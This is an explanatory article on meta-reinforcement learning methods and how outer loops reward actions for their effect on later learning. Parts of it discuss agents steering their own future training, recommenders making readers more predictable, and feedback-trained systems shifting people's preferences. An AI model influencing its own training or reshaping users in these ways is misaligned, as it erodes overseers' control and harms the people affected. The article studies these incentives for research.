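# Meta-learning in reinforcement learning and strategies that exploit future training

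## What is meta-reinforcement learning, and what counts as acting on one's own future training?

Meta-reinforcement learning is a set of machine-learning methods for training an agent to learn new tasks quickly. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a very large amount of trial and error to train an agent to do one task well. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same kind within a few attempts. The training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to a single task. The slower outer loop adjusts the agent, or selects among several agents, based on the results of that adaptation. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025 as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*) describes this as learning that needs a lot of data to produce a learner that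 needs little.

The idea is much older than deep learning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) cites work by Jürgen Schmidhuber from 1987, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1996 paper by Schmidhuber and colleagues that used the term "meta-reinforcement learning". The deep-learning versions date from November 2016, when a group at Berkeley and OpenAI and a group at DeepMind published very similar methods, and from March 2017, when Finn and colleagues published a rather different one.

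The outer loop scores an agent on how well it performs after adapting, so an action can earn credit for its effect on the adaptation, which is not the case in ordinary training, at least in theory. An action that sacrifices reward now can score higher overall if it improves later learning. Researchers wanted harmless versions of this, such as exploring an unfamiliar maze before heading for the exit. But the same scoring could also reward unwelcome behaviour, such as making users more predictable or steering the next round of training.

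### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Beck and colleagues use a robot chef as their example, and it will do for the basic terms. At each moment the robot is in some state (where it stands, what is on the stove). It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the reward function attaches to what happened. Its policy is the rule by which it acts: written $\pi(a\mid s)$, it gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose parameters (the many numbers that training adjusts) fix those probabilities. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to end, say one dinner. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

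$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward remains, and a learner trained this way is called myopic.

Many of the methods in this field improve a policy by following a policy gradient, and the simplest version is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The agent runs its current policy for some episodes and keeps a record. For each recorded action, the algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would make that action more likely, and then makes the change in proportion to the episode's return. Actions from high-return episodes gain probability at the expense of the rest. In symbols, with parameters $\theta$ and expected return $J$, the direction of the change is

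$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,G\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over episodes. One such change to the parameters is an update. REINFORCE needs no model of how the kitchen works, and the price is noise: a lucky episode promotes every action in it, wise or foolish. Beck and colleagues note that a single step can even leave the policy worse than before.

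The data in this formula come from the policy that the update then changes, but the return $G$ stops at the end of the episode. If the robot does something today that leads to a better update, and so to better dinners next week, the formula gives that action no credit for those dinners. Meta-reinforcement learning extends the return past the end of the episode.

### Two ways to build an inner loop

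Seen from far enough away, a reinforcement-learning algorithm is a function: data goes in and a policy comes out. People usually write that function by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning a training process learns some or all of it, and the learned function is the inner loop. The process needs a supply of tasks to learn from, which for the chef means many kitchens with the pots in different cupboards. In each kitchen the agent spends one trial, a series of $H$ episodes on the same task, and the outer loop changes the agent so as to raise

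$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1}G_k\Big]$$

where $G_k$ is the return of episode $k$, the numbering starts at zero, and the average runs over tasks and over trials on them. $K$ is the number of free episodes at the start. With $K=0$ every burnt dinner counts. With $K=3$ the robot may open every drawer and ruin three meals, provided that the later ones are good. A free period therefore allows more risk-taking, as Beck and colleagues observe, and the agent learns to explore differently depending on whether it has one.

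Finn and colleagues' method, MAML, keeps ordinary gradient learning as the inner loop and learns only where it starts. Take a batch of tasks. On task $i$, run the current policy for a few episodes and make one policy-gradient step:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the task (in reinforcement learning, the expected return with a minus sign in front) and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Then run the adapted policy, with parameters $\theta_i'$, for some fresh episodes, and use those to change the starting point:

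$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

with $\beta$ as the outer step size. The detail to notice is that the loss belongs to the adapted parameters while the gradient is with respect to the original ones. The outer loop thus moves $\theta$ towards a place from which one step of learning goes a long way, and in the simplest version it does not care how well the policy at $\theta$ performs before that step. The calculation takes a gradient through a gradient. The literature calls the result a meta-gradient: the gradient of a later result with respect to something that influenced an earlier update.

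*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) instead places the inner loop in the memory of a recurrent neural network. The network carries this memory, called its "hidden state", from one step to the next. At every step it takes in the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The memory lasts through a trial, which is a series of episodes on the same task, and is wiped when a new trial starts. The outer loop is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, except that it maximises the discounted reward of the whole trial. Each action is therefore scored by a cross-episode return, which includes reward from later episodes in the trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent survey, describes the method by the same difference in speed, with the weights changing only once every several episodes and the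 memory adapting in between. The survey calls the split between the two loops theoretical because a single network holds both.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown odds. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 units of reward on average, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index (a hand-made rule that is optimal under certain idealised conditions) and 49.9 for picking at random. With fifty arms and 500 pulls, the network collected less than the Gittins approximation, 438.9 against 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins rule's performance when it learned by imitating that rule, so its memory could hold a good enough strategy, but the slow outer algorithm had failed to find it. In other experiments in this area too, the strategy an outer loop finds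 in practice can differ from the one it favours in principle.

Wang and colleagues built nearly the same system but focused more on what happens after training. They trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its parameters by setting the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. The network still improved within each task, and it beat two standard hand-made algorithms, though not the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its inputs, performance dropped to chance. They stress that the learning procedure inside the trained network can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained it, including in how fast it learns and how it explores.

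A policy gradient needs several episodes to produce a useful estimate, so a MAML-style chef may touch a hot stove more than once before it learns not to, while a memory-based chef can learn from a single burn. But a memory-based chef that never encountered a stove during training probably won't work out how to use one, whereas a MAML-style chef might learn to with enough data. Beck and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between specialising in the training tasks and generalising beyond them.

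### Three routes from behaviour to later learning

The mildest way for an agent to affect its own learning is through the data that its next update uses. The robot's data will show where the spices are if it opens every drawer today, but not if it goes straight for the familiar pan. Beck and colleagues point out that in supervised meta-learning each task comes as a fixed dataset, whereas in meta-reinforcement learning the policy collects the experience from which it will next adapt. In MAML, the initial policy gathers the pre-update data, so its actions help determine the adapted policy. The exact meta-gradient has a separate term for this dependence, but many implementations omit that term.

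An agent can also change the environment that will produce its later data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score rises if its predictions improve or if its readers become more predictable. Inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones, and seeing a fake story may make a reader more interested in similar ones. Such shifts can also be desirable. For example, a collision-warning system is meant to make its own predictions false, because drivers who are warned can avoid the crash.

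Other learners are also part of an agent's environment. If a second robot is learning in the same kitchen, the robot chef can act in ways that steer the second robot's updates, which will change the chef's own later experience. This is called opponent shaping, although the agents may be partners.

Collecting different data and changing the environment overlap somewhat, because in reinforcement learning every policy influences the data it collects. You can usually tell them apart by checking whether a newcomer would find the environment changed afterwards. A newcomer to the kitchen would find it unchanged if the chef had only looked into the drawers, but would have a different kitchen to learn if the chef had rearranged them.

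The last route is to change the reward or the training text, so that the same experience produces a different update. Suppose the owner's ratings serve as the reward, and the chef's cooking slowly shifts the owner's taste towards whatever is easy to make. The same easy dinner then earns a higher rating next month, which changes the update. Krueger and colleagues raise this problem for systems that learn from human feedback, which can score well by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. (The owner's taste is arguably part of the environment too, so the boundary is not sharp here either.) Some designs open this route on purpose, for example by letting a learned function supply the reward, or by letting a language model write a self-edit, which is training text and settings for its own next update.

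### Memory, parameters and goals

The word "learning" refers to two different processes in these experiments. MAML's inner loop changes the parameters, whereas in a trained RL² agent, as in the frozen network of Wang and colleagues, the parameters stay fixed and only the contents of memory change. This second kind of learning is in-context adaptation, a change of behaviour through memory or text in the input, with no change to the parameters. A language model does much the same when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

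Suppose an RL² agent spends its first episode searching a maze and uses what it found in the second. It gives up some reward in the first episode to gain information it will keep in memory. The outer loop treats the whole trial as one continuous sequence, so this behaviour is close to ordinary planning over a longer period. The outer loop does update the weights after the trial, but the trial's reward gives the agent no incentive to influence that update. The agent's exploration is therefore good evidence that cross-episode return can produce investment in later knowledge, but only weak evidence that agents will try to influence gradient steps on their own parameters.

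It isn't settled whether the memory amounts to a learning algorithm. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposes a simpler account, in which the memory holds a belief about which of the familiar tasks the agent is facing. The paper compares RL² with a second agent, RL¹, that has no means of implementing a learning algorithm. Both came to search for a goal in the first episode and walk straight to it in the second, with similar learning curves and final performance. Recognising the task is therefore enough to produce this behaviour in such environments. This is a reason for caution in concluding from good second-episode scores that an agent "has learned to learn", though it doesn't directly show what the RL² network computes.

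An agent can reliably act in ways that lead to good later updates without representing those updates, predicting anything about them, or having them as a goal. Suppose that an outer loop keeps the agents whose early actions happened to lead to good later updates. After enough rounds, the surviving agents take those actions reliably, because selection needs only variation among the agents and a score to select on.

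One of the agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiments has a policy with a single adjustable number, which sets the probability of choosing one of two actions. Although the inner loop counts only immediate reward, an outer loop could push that number towards the action that leads to reward later. A single number can't hold a model of the future, so any foresight the system shows comes from the outer loop's selection process.

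An agent with a represented goal would have an internal model of how its actions affect later training, and would use that model to choose actions. If an action stops helping, an agent with only a selected habit continues until the outer loop removes the habit, whereas an agent with a represented goal could change course as soon as it detected the difference. The two may behave identically in the original training environment, so scores from that environment alone cannot distinguish them. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting what the agent will do in a new environment, though it may matter little for how much damage the behaviour does in the original one.

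### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A training process can give an agent an incentive to influence its own later learning without the agent acting on it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three levels of incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour at above-chance rates. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

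Suppose a news app learns to predict its readers' clicks, and some readers are easier to predict than others. Its accuracy would go up if the difficult readers left, so there is an incentive to drive them away, whether or not the app acts on it. A myopic learning algorithm, which counts only the current click and ignores who returns later, can keep that incentive hidden. Adding an outer loop may reveal it. For instance, population-based training runs many learners side by side and copies the more successful ones over the rest, so departing readers affect the scores that decide which learners survive. Even then, the app may not act on the incentive. It may be too hard to learn which stories drive which readers off, or there may be more to gain from simply predicting better.

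The engineer in this example never changed the performance measure, which was accuracy throughout. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure does not fully specify what designers want, because the choice of learning algorithm also helps determine how a system will improve its score.

Hiding an incentive is weaker than removing it. For example, a model would score better on its final test if it were fitted to the answers, so machine-learning researchers routinely keep the test data away from it. The incentive still exists, and it stays hidden only as long as the model has no access to the data. Hiding an incentive also does not rule out the behaviour it would encourage. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers may still change them by accident.

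The grades also make negative results hard to interpret. When a learner fails to exploit some influence over its future data, the incentive may be hidden, or the learner may have been too small, the training too short or the random seed unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. In a richer environment, a learner could behave well for any of these reasons.

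## How does an outer loop reward an action for its effect on a later update?

Suppose an agent gets two pulls on a slot machine with three arms. The safe arm always pays 0.6. The payoffs of the other two arms, A and B, depend on which of two equally likely tasks the agent is facing. In one task A pays 1 and B pays nothing, and in the other it is the reverse. One pull of A or B identifies the task, because a zero from A means that B is the good arm, but a pull of the safe arm gives the agent no information about the task.

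An agent that tests A on its first pull gets 0.5 on average and then a certain 1, which makes 1.5. An agent that plays safe gets 0.6 and then, knowing no more than before, can do no better than another 0.6, which makes 1.2. A myopic learner compares 0.5 with 0.6 and plays safe. An outer loop that gives the second pull a weight $w$ prefers testing whenever

$$0.5+w>0.6+0.6w,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>0.25$$

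So the later reward doesn't need much weight. But the inequality only shows which first pull is better. An outer loop changes parameters, so it needs some way for a reward on the second pull to change the probability of an action on the first.

### A gradient with two terms

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this route for MAML-style learners, whose inner loop is a policy-gradient step. Let $\tau$ be the pre-update data: a trajectory, meaning the record of states, actions and rewards that the agent collects with its starting parameters $\theta$. The inner loop is a function $U$ that turns $\theta$ and $\tau$ into adapted parameters $\theta'=U(\theta,\tau)$. The adapted policy then produces a new trajectory $\tau'$ with total reward $R(\tau')$. Write $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the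 policy at $\theta$ produces $\tau$. (The environment's own randomness also enters this probability, but it doesn't depend on $\theta$ and drops out of the derivatives.)

The usual way to write the objective for one task averages over the later trajectory alone:

$$\int R(\tau')\,\pi_{U(\theta)}(\tau')\,d\tau'$$

Here $U$ depends on $\theta$ and nothing else, so the formula has no place for the fact that different data would have led to a different update. Stadie and colleagues therefore average over the data as well:

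$$J(\theta)=\iint R(\tau')\,\pi_{U(\theta,\tau)}(\tau')\,\pi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau\,d\tau'$$

Now $\theta$ occurs in two places, once inside the update and once in the probability of the data, and the product rule gives a piece for each:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\iint R(\tau')\Big[\pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_{U(\theta,\tau)}(\tau')+\pi_{U(\theta,\tau)}(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)\Big]d\tau\,d\tau'$$

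Neither piece is an average over trajectories yet, so running the agent would not give an estimate of it. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which also produces REINFORCE, supplies the missing probability in each:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{U(\theta,\tau)}(\tau')}_{\text{adaptation term}}+\underbrace{R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)}_{\text{data term}}\Big]$$

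The adaptation term takes the data as given and improves the starting point for learning from them, which is what MAML, as published, does.

The data term changes how likely the data were to be collected, by raising or lowering the probability of every action in $\tau$ according to $R(\tau')$, the reward earned after the update. The reward inside $\tau$ gives those actions no credit, because $J$ includes only what the adapted policy earns. It still matters as information, since $U$ uses it to compute the step. For example, this term doesn't penalize a robot chef for ruining a dinner while finding out where everything is.

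The slot machine shows how much depends on the data term. Fix the inner loop as a simple rule: on the second pull, take whichever arm must pay 1, and if that is unknown take the safe arm. Let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability $p$ of testing on the first pull, through the usual S-shaped logistic function. The rule contains no $\theta$, so the adaptation term is zero. In the data term, testing has a later reward of 1 behind it and playing safe has 0.6, and the average works out as

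$$p(1-p)\,(1-0.6)=0.4\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive, so testing becomes more likely. An ordinary policy gradient on the first pull's own reward would give $p(1-p)(0.5-0.6)=-0.1\,p(1-p)$, which would make testing less likely. If both rewards count, and the second has weight $w$, the sum is $p(1-p)(0.4w-0.1)$, where only the data term, $0.4w\,p(1-p)$, favors testing. The sum changes sign at $w=0.25$, the threshold from before.

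E-MAML uses both terms. It runs the same loop as MAML, but its changes to $\theta$ credit the actions before the update as well as those after it. The starting policy has to do all of the exploring if there is only one inner step. Adding more steps lets the intermediate policies explore too, but makes it harder to assign credit among the policies.

The E in E-MAML stands for exploration. Stadie and colleagues had expected the data term to make agents explore more, since it reinforces collecting useful data regardless of the reward earned along the way, but they wrote that "the validity of this interpretation remains an open question". The algebra shows only that the term reinforces whatever data tend to precede good performance after the update. Those data may be informative, or they may just happen to push the parameters in a good direction, and the term reinforces both.

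### How the original MAML code lost the data term

Stadie and colleagues thought the problem was that the objective left out the effect of the data. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued instead, in *ProMP*, that the MAML objective is sound and the fault was in the code that estimated its gradient.

Their argument turns on what the inner step is. In theory MAML moves along the gradient of *expected* return, and that expectation already depends on how likely each trajectory is under $\theta$. To get the meta-gradient, one has to differentiate this step again:

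$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\Big(\nabla^2_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)^{\top}\Big)\Big]$$

The $\nabla^2$ term comes from differentiating the log-probability a second time, and the outer product next to it comes from the change in how often each trajectory occurs.

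Automatic differentiation software does not account for that change, because the agent has already collected its trajectories and they are now fixed numbers. The program builds a stand-in function, log-probability times return, whose first derivative is the correct policy gradient. Its second derivative is wrong because it contains the $\nabla^2$ part but not the outer product. The outer product is the part that carries credit back to the pre-update data, so the original implementation gave those data no credit.

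This bug is easy to miss because the code still runs and the agent still improves, since the adaptation term alone can find good starting points. Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *MAME*, describe the result as a policy that adapts quickly when it has relevant experience but has not been trained to gather it. On the three-arm machine with the fixed rule, the estimator would return exactly zero, so the agent would never learn to test.

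### Two ways of giving credit to the data

Rothfuss and colleagues then compared two ways of restoring the credit. E-MAML uses their "formulation II", here called the sampled-update formulation. The inner loop computes its update from the particular trajectories the agent collected, and the objective then averages the results over the possible sets of trajectories. MAML's objective is "formulation I", the expected-update formulation, in which the update itself is computed from an average over possible trajectories.

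In the sampled-update version, the credit for the data is the data term above, $R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$. Rothfuss and colleagues print this term with an extra factor $\alpha$, the inner step size, which does not appear in their appendix derivation. They point out that this amounts to standard reinforcement learning on the starting policy, with later reward as the signal and the update treated as another unknown part of the environment. This credit requires only that reward earned after an update counts towards actions taken before it, so no derivative has to pass through the update.

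The expected-update version gives credit differently:

$$\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\;\Big[\big(R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big)^{\top}\big(R(\tau')\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau')\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is an inner product of two directions. One is the push that trajectory $\tau$ gave to the parameters during the inner update. The other is the direction in which, judging by the later data, the adapted parameters ought to move to earn still more. An inner product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, so a trajectory earns credit for having pushed the parameters far, and for having pushed them in a direction that pays. Credit here goes directly to an effect on the gradient step. (The same calculation can run through another agent's update, which is one basis for opponent shaping.)

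The early reward $R(\tau)$ appears again in this formula, but it scales the inner update instead of counting toward the agent's return. In the slot machine example, if the inner loop is a plain policy-gradient step on raw returns, a test pull that pays nothing produces no update and so earns no credit, even though it identified the task just as well as a pull that paid 1. The outer loop can only reward information that the inner loop can use. ProMP's final algorithm replaces raw returns with advantages, which measure how much better an action did than expected, so a pull that pays zero when more was expected can push the policy away from that arm.

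Rothfuss and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring the expected-update credit. If the agent collects twenty trajectories before an update, the sampled-update formula multiplies all twenty by the same later reward, whether or not each one helped, while the expected-update formula credits each trajectory for its own effect on the update. They also argue that the sampled-update credit ignores how the adapted policy depends on the starting policy, so its changes to $\theta$ can oppose those of the adaptation term.

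The paper tests this in a two-dimensional square world where each task is to reach one of the four corners. The agent gets reward only near the correct corner and has three inner updates to find it. MAML's original implementation did not learn a sound exploration strategy and failed. E-MAML learned long but random paths, and its adapted policy slightly missed the target. The paper's own estimator, which follows the expected-update formulation, learned to visit the four regions in a consistent pattern and then solved the task. In a simpler world, a line with a goal at 1 or −1 and a policy with two parameters, the expected-update gradients also led to the optimum faster and more steadily.

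Despite these results, the sampled-update formulation more faithfully describes what the agent will face when it gets only one pull before the update, as on the slot machine. Rothfuss and colleagues treat the two formulations as the same objective with different gradients, but that holds exactly only if the inner loop sees enough data for its sampled step to match the expected one, and one pull is too little.

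The ProMP paper's other evidence comes from simulated robots that must learn to run forwards or backwards, or to cope with altered bodies. On these tasks E-MAML scored about the same as MAML, which the paper takes as a sign that E-MAML's credit for the data does little. But many of these tasks give reward at nearly every step, so an agent hardly needs to explore to find out which task it is in. In a footnote, Stadie and colleagues had already urged researchers to stop using the half-cheetah, one of the six environments in the ProMP comparison, because it was too easy to be a useful benchmark.

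### The price is noise

Leaving out the data term was a mistake, but it made the gradient less noisy. Most later fixes were meant to recover the credit for an action's effect on the later update without bringing back too much of the noise.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a general fix, an estimator called DiCE. It multiplies each reward by the ratio of the probability of the actions so far to a copy of that probability that the software treats as a constant. The ratio always equals 1, so it doesn't change any values, but its derivative isn't zero. The ratio remains after each differentiation, so the software can differentiate the probability a second time. On average, this gives all the terms of the second derivative. But the ratio covers every action up to the reward, so the second derivative contains products of terms for actions at different moments, which are very hard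 to estimate from a handful of episodes.

ProMP's low-variance estimator gives each action its own ratio and multiplies it by the reward from that action onwards. This keeps the products of each action's gradient with itself and drops those between different moments. Dropping these terms biases the estimate, but Rothfuss and colleagues accept the bias because, under certain conditions, the terms vanish as the policy approaches a local optimum. In three of their environments, the standard deviation of the DiCE gradients, relative to their size, was on average 60% higher than with the low-variance estimator, and DiCE learned slowly. The full ProMP algorithm also limits how far each outer step may move the policy, so that it can safely take several steps from one batch of data. It did better than MAML and E-MAML in all six environments of the main comparison.

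*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) made the trade-off more exact. It studies the sampled-update form of the data term, which it calls the "sampling correction", and finds that its variance grows with the number of trajectories in the inner loop, even though more data usually reduces variance. Every trajectory used by an update affects the parameters that follow, so each one adds noise to the correction. More tasks per outer step still reduce the noise. The paper proposes multiplying the correction by a weight $\lambda$, where $\lambda=1$ gives an unbiased gradient and smaller values reduce variance but introduce bias. Stadie and colleagues had earlier mentioned a similar parameter that interpolates between MAML and E-MAML.

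The paper compares $\lambda$ to a discount factor, and on the slot machine it behaves like one. If both pulls count in full, the gradient becomes $p(1-p)(0.4\lambda-0.1)$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is below 0.25. An engineer who sets $\lambda$ to 0.2 for stability therefore trains the agent to play safe, even though the stated objective still favours testing. A choice that looks like a detail of estimation can thus determine whether the agent is trained to invest in later updates.

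Longer inner loops make the errors worse, at least in the worst case. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves an upper bound on the bias of the meta-gradient after $n$ inner steps. The bound contains the factor

$$(B+\hat\Delta_H)^{\,n-1}$$

where $B$ is a constant that grows with the inner step size and $\hat\Delta_H$ is the largest error in the average estimate of the inner loop's second derivatives. The missing outer product in the MAML code is an error of just this kind, and so are the terms that ProMP drops on purpose. Because the factor is a power of $n-1$, the guarantee weakens exponentially with each further step. An upper bound doesn't show that real training gets this bad, but it gives some reason to doubt that credit will travel accurately through a long chain of updates.

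### A separate policy for gathering data

Gurumurthy and colleagues instead questioned the use of one set of parameters both to explore and, after one small gradient step, to exploit what was found, as in MAML, E-MAML and ProMP. One step may not change the policy enough if good exploration means wandering along a wide arc and good exploitation means walking straight to a goal.

MAME therefore trains two policies. An exploration policy collects the pre-update data, which MAME uses to adapt a vector $z$ of 32 numbers that starts at zero in every task. It adapts $z$ by learning to predict the reward over the next 15 steps, rather than by a policy gradient. The exploitation policy then acts with the adapted $z$ as an input. The outer loop trains the exploration policy only to produce useful updates to $z$, rewarding each step according to how well the change in $z$ caused by that step's data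 lines up with the direction that increases later reward.

Noise was a problem here too. Training became unstable with plain DiCE gradients for the exploration policy, and Gurumurthy and colleagues had to subtract a learned estimate of the expected credit. They also tried E-MAML's kind of credit, which reinforces exploration according to the later reward. In the four-corner world, this variant was less stable but still performed well, better than the ProMP results would suggest. A variant that kept the separate exploration policy but went back to a policy gradient in the inner loop did poorly, because the data came from a policy quite unlike the one being updated.

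On the six locomotion tasks, MAME eventually matched or outperformed ProMP, though it learned more slowly at first on two of them. MAME's performance also held up when Gurumurthy and colleagues cut the number of pre-update trajectories from 20 to 2, while ProMP's got worse.

Crediting exploration for its effect on a later update is more principled than crediting it for immediate reward, but it does not always produce better behaviour. In one of their smaller experiments, the goal lay somewhere on a semicircle, and the agent had two exploratory trajectories to locate it. With credit from the later update, the exploration policy learned to search. But it learned a more useful strategy, sweeping around the edge, in a variant that rewarded exploration for the immediate reward it collected.

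### The same credit through memory

RL² agents need none of this machinery, because they adapt through memory and have no inner gradient step to differentiate. The outer loop can apply the ordinary policy gradient to the cross-episode return:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,h_t)\sum_{j\ge t}r_j\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the content of memory at step $t$, and the formula omits the discount for simplicity. The inner sum runs to the end of the trial, so an early action gets some of the credit for later episodes. On the slot machine, testing has a return of 1.5 and playing safe has a return of 1.2, so the gradient on the probability of testing is $0.3\,p(1-p)$, which matches the earlier formula with $w=1$.

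Beck and colleagues explain why this works by treating the task's identity as a hidden part of the environment's state, so identifying the task is another useful thing for the agent to do. The best possible policy for this problem, called Bayes-optimal, balances the information an action brings against the reward lost by taking it, given what the agent still doesn't know. RL² approximates this policy directly.

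Stadie and colleagues nevertheless suspected that RL² agents gave too little weight to early exploration, and built a variant called E-RL². It divides the episodes of a trial into exploratory and exploiting ones. The network receives every reward as an input during both kinds, so it can learn from all of them. When the outer loop computes the return, though, it sets the rewards from exploratory episodes to zero:

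$$R_i=\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{j}\,r_j\,\chi_j$$

where $\chi_j$ is 1 if step $j$ belongs to an exploiting episode and 0 otherwise. In their experiments the agent had three exploratory episodes, and its score came from the fourth and fifth. They describe E-RL² as less principled than E-MAML, since no derivation led to it. It did get the best final score in Krazy World, a grid environment that they designed to require exploration.

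Setting those rewards to zero gives the agent a different objective. With the original payoffs, testing is better under both objectives, by 1.5 to 1.2 for RL² and by 1 to 0.6 for E-RL². If the safe arm's reward rises to 0.9, testing still brings 1.5 over the two pulls but playing safe brings 1.8, so RL² should play safe. E-RL² counts only the second pull, where testing brings 1 and playing safe brings 0.9, so it still tests. If the first pull's reward does count, this is the wrong choice, because testing loses 0.4 on the first pull and gains only 0.1 on the second.

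## Do meta-trained agents give up reward now in order to learn more for later?

On the three-arm slot machine, testing an unknown arm lowers reward by 0.1 on the first pull and raises it by 0.4 on the second. An agent that has learned to make this trade should do slightly worse at the start than an agent trained only for immediate reward, and clearly better afterwards. But a weak start can also have other causes, such as unfinished training. And if the training objective gives early reward no weight, as in E-RL², an agent that passes up early reward isn't giving up anything it was trained to maximize.

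### Krazy World and the mazes

In 2018 Stadie and colleagues compared MAML, E-MAML, RL² and E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid whose rules change from one world to the next. The agent earns one point for each goal square it reaches and then keeps playing, but stepping on a death square ends the episode. It slides over ice, needs a key to pass a lock, and can't move once it runs out of energy. A new world can swap the colours, so that the colour that marked goals now marks death, and scramble the controls, so that "down" moves the agent up. The agent sees only the three-by-three block around it and has to find out what most things do by trying them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged 1.2 points per world after 5 million steps of practice in each one, while people averaged 2.7.

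The experiment used 32 training worlds and 64 test worlds. After each outer-loop update, the agent adapted briefly to the test worlds, and its score afterward gave one point on the learning curve. MAML and E-MAML adapted with a single policy-gradient step. RL² and E-RL² adapted over three episodes and were scored on the next two.

On Krazy World, E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million steps. E-RL² overtook it at around 14 million and levelled off by 25 million. MAML needed much longer than E-MAML but ended up close to it, so crediting pre-update data mostly sped up training in this environment and had little effect on the final result.

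RL² did comparatively badly, and its results varied a lot. When Stadie and colleagues inspected its trajectories by hand, they saw the agent find one goal square and then stop exploring.

Stadie and colleagues also measured exploration more directly, by counting the share of tile types an agent visited, its deaths and the goals it reached. Deaths are a useful measure because a good explorer should step on a death square exactly once. E-MAML was the most consistent at checking every tile type, RL² tended to reach fewer goals, and the two new algorithms did better overall. They call these measures heuristic, and claim only that the agents were learning to identify their world, at least to some extent.

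Of the four agents, only RL² was trained to count the reward from the early episodes, so only RL² had to trade reward now for knowledge later. It was also the one that stopped exploring. The comparison isn't quite fair to RL², because the scores came from the fourth and fifth episodes, which E-RL² trained for, whereas RL² trained for all five. Still, a second goal would have kept yielding reward in every later episode, so it seems more likely that the outer loop settled on this policy too early than that stopping was the best policy.

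The ranking was different in the mazes, which were 20 squares by 20, with a random starting point, a goal to find and a penalty for walking into walls. RL² and E-RL² did better here than MAML and E-MAML, which Stadie and colleagues attribute to memory being more useful in a maze. The gradient-based agents, MAML and E-MAML, quickly discovered the wall penalty, but MAML typically learned little else. E-MAML and RL² occasionally solved a maze, and E-RL² solved many. So in the mazes, crediting the early data did improve the gradient-based method's final result.

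E-MAML is also the only method, in these experiments or the language-agent experiments below, that takes a gradient step between the exploration and the score used to credit it. Its results are therefore the most direct evidence here that an outer loop can train an agent to collect data for updating its own parameters.

### LaMer: up to three attempts at the same puzzle

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the cross-episode return to language models. Its method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at a puzzle, always from the same starting position, and ends the trial at the first success. If an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. It then starts again with that text and the record of its earlier attempts in its input.

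Number the attempts from zero, and let $g_t^{(n)}$ be the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, with the usual discount inside the attempt. LaMer scores an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ by

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\delta^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

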